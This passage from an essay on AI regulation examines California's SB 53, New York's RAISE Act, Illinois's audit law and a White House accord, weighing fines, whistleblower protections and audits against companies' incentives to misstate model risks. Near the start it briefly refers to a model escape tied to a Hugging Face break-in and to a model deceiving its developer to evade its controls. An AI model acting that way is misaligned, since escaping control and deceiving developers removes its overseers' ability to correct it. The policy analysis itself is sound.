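Late in the process, the legislature cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so an escape like the one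 that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have to qualify under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls.

Another late change removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use only internally, which may be their most powerful. Large developers instead send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. This could work like the private channels for warnings discussed earlier, if officials have the expertise to act on what they read.

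### Protecting employees who speak up

Protecting whistleblowers may matter more than the fine, because prosecutors can't punish a lie they never discover. According to a summary of *SB 53*, covered employees may report information to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

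The protection has gaps. Legislators removed contractors from it, and the listed channels don't include posts to the general public, like Jacob Coxon's. An employee who thinks a chief executive sounds too calm in interviews might also struggle to point to a specific danger.

Even so, a higher chance of exposure can change a company's decision. In the earlier example where the winner no longer needed anyone's trust, concealment was the better choice with a 40% chance of exposure. If whistleblowers raised that chance to 60%, the expected loss would rise from 3.6 to 5.4. That is more than the gain of 5, so honesty would be the better choice.

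*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the attorney general will also publish a yearly summary of employees' reports without identifying anyone. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, people became more skeptical of silence once they knew how often others had withheld bad news. The summaries could provide a little of that information about AI companies, but they won't show which company to distrust.

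### A million-dollar fine and an $81 billion share sale

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million, and about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

Suppose a company expects to raise $81 billion, and a false statement about its safety would increase this by a thousandth of one percent, or $810,000. If the company has a 40% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $400,000. The fine alone wouldn't deter the company, although the penalties for misleading investors might.

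To deter a lie worth $1 billion when the chance of punishment is 40%, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a court could reach that figure only by counting more than 2,500 violations. The cap also means that once a lie is serious enough to attract the maximum fine, making it bigger doesn't increase the penalty, unlike in Kartik's model.

Larger fines would help while the race is going on, but they wouldn't solve the power shift problem. A company that expects to dominate the world economy if it wins won't worry much about a later fine, and if it loses, it may be bankrupt. Penalties that take effect during the race avoid this problem. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, keeping it off the market for 60 days would cost its developer about $1.6 billion. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, as well as internal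 training and use, when a model poses an unacceptable risk. If regulators could also use that power against companies that had misreported the danger, a company that lied to protect its lead would risk losing it.

Companies can also face lawsuits for the harm they cause. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that new laws should not weaken this liability and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

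### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Its main addition to California's rules is a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. This gives companies less time to decide how to present an embarrassing incident.

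Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final version only requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, so a developer could comply by reporting no outside involvement.

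An audit can turn claims that outsiders can't check into something closer to verifiable disclosure, but much depends on who designs it. A company that could choose its own auditor and the auditor's methods might pick a weak test and reassure the public while reporting every result accurately, as in the earlier example based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's work.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month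 later.

Signing the accord constrained the companies a little, since anyone will be able to see which of them haven't hired an auditor by the December deadline. It will be harder to tell whether an auditor is any good, especially as the companies have to choose one before the standards exist. An opportunistic company could meet the deadline as easily as a sincere one, so compliance will be weak evidence of a company's intentions until the auditors publish findings the companies dislike.

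Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more than an auditor who visits once a year. Patell and Guest note that a country trying to prove its restraint has to show both that its known AI systems are harmless and that it has no secret ones. Similarly, a visiting auditor might inspect every model a company discloses and still miss a secret one. Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees have a better chance of hearing about a secret model, and could also confirm whether a delay in training was real. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants the law to require them at every frontier company.

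That would also help with doubts about companies' calls for a slowdown. Anthropic has said that an industry-wide pause would hold only if companies could credibly show that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's call for a slowdown is genuine and thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". With inspectors in every leading company, regulators would depend less on guesses about what Amodei wants.

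### Would companies just say less?

One objection to punishing misleading statements is that an honest company may stop talking about danger altogether. Suppose a frank interview about catastrophic risk would earn a company trust worth 2, but a court has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it misleading, and the company would then lose 60 through fines, legal fees and bad publicity. The expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain, so the company's lawyers cancel the interview. If the good-faith exception reduces the chance of error to 2%, the expected loss falls to 1.2 and the interview goes ahead.

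The exception therefore protects candor, but it also gives dishonest executives a defense, since a prosecutor may be unable to show what they believed. Required reports help because a company can't avoid them by keeping quiet, and because they leave a record of what its staff had found. They don't help with interviews and blog posts, where a cautious company can still say nothing.

Some of that silence would be useful. Suppose a company gains 4 if people believe its claim that its model is safe. If the legal risk of making the claim reduces that gain by 1 when the model is safe and by 6 when it is dangerous, only companies with safe models will make it. The public can then learn something from a company's refusal to call its model safe. Without the legal risk, every company would make the claim, so it wouldn't help the public tell safe models from dangerous ones.

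SB 53 forbids exaggerating a danger as well as playing it down, so in principle it could discourage warnings. In practice, false reassurances are easier to disprove than false warnings, because an accident can show that a model wasn't safe, while a warning may be true even if no accident has happened. Other lawsuits are a greater threat to honest warnings when they use a company's disclosures as evidence against it, as California's suit against OpenAI does.

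So far SB 53 hasn't obviously silenced anyone. In its first year, the heads of several leading companies called publicly for a slowdown, and Anthropic told investors that its technology could threaten humanity's existence. But the law's fines are too small to deter a profitable lie or frighten an honest executive, so this candor doesn't show how companies would behave if a misleading statement could cost them billions.
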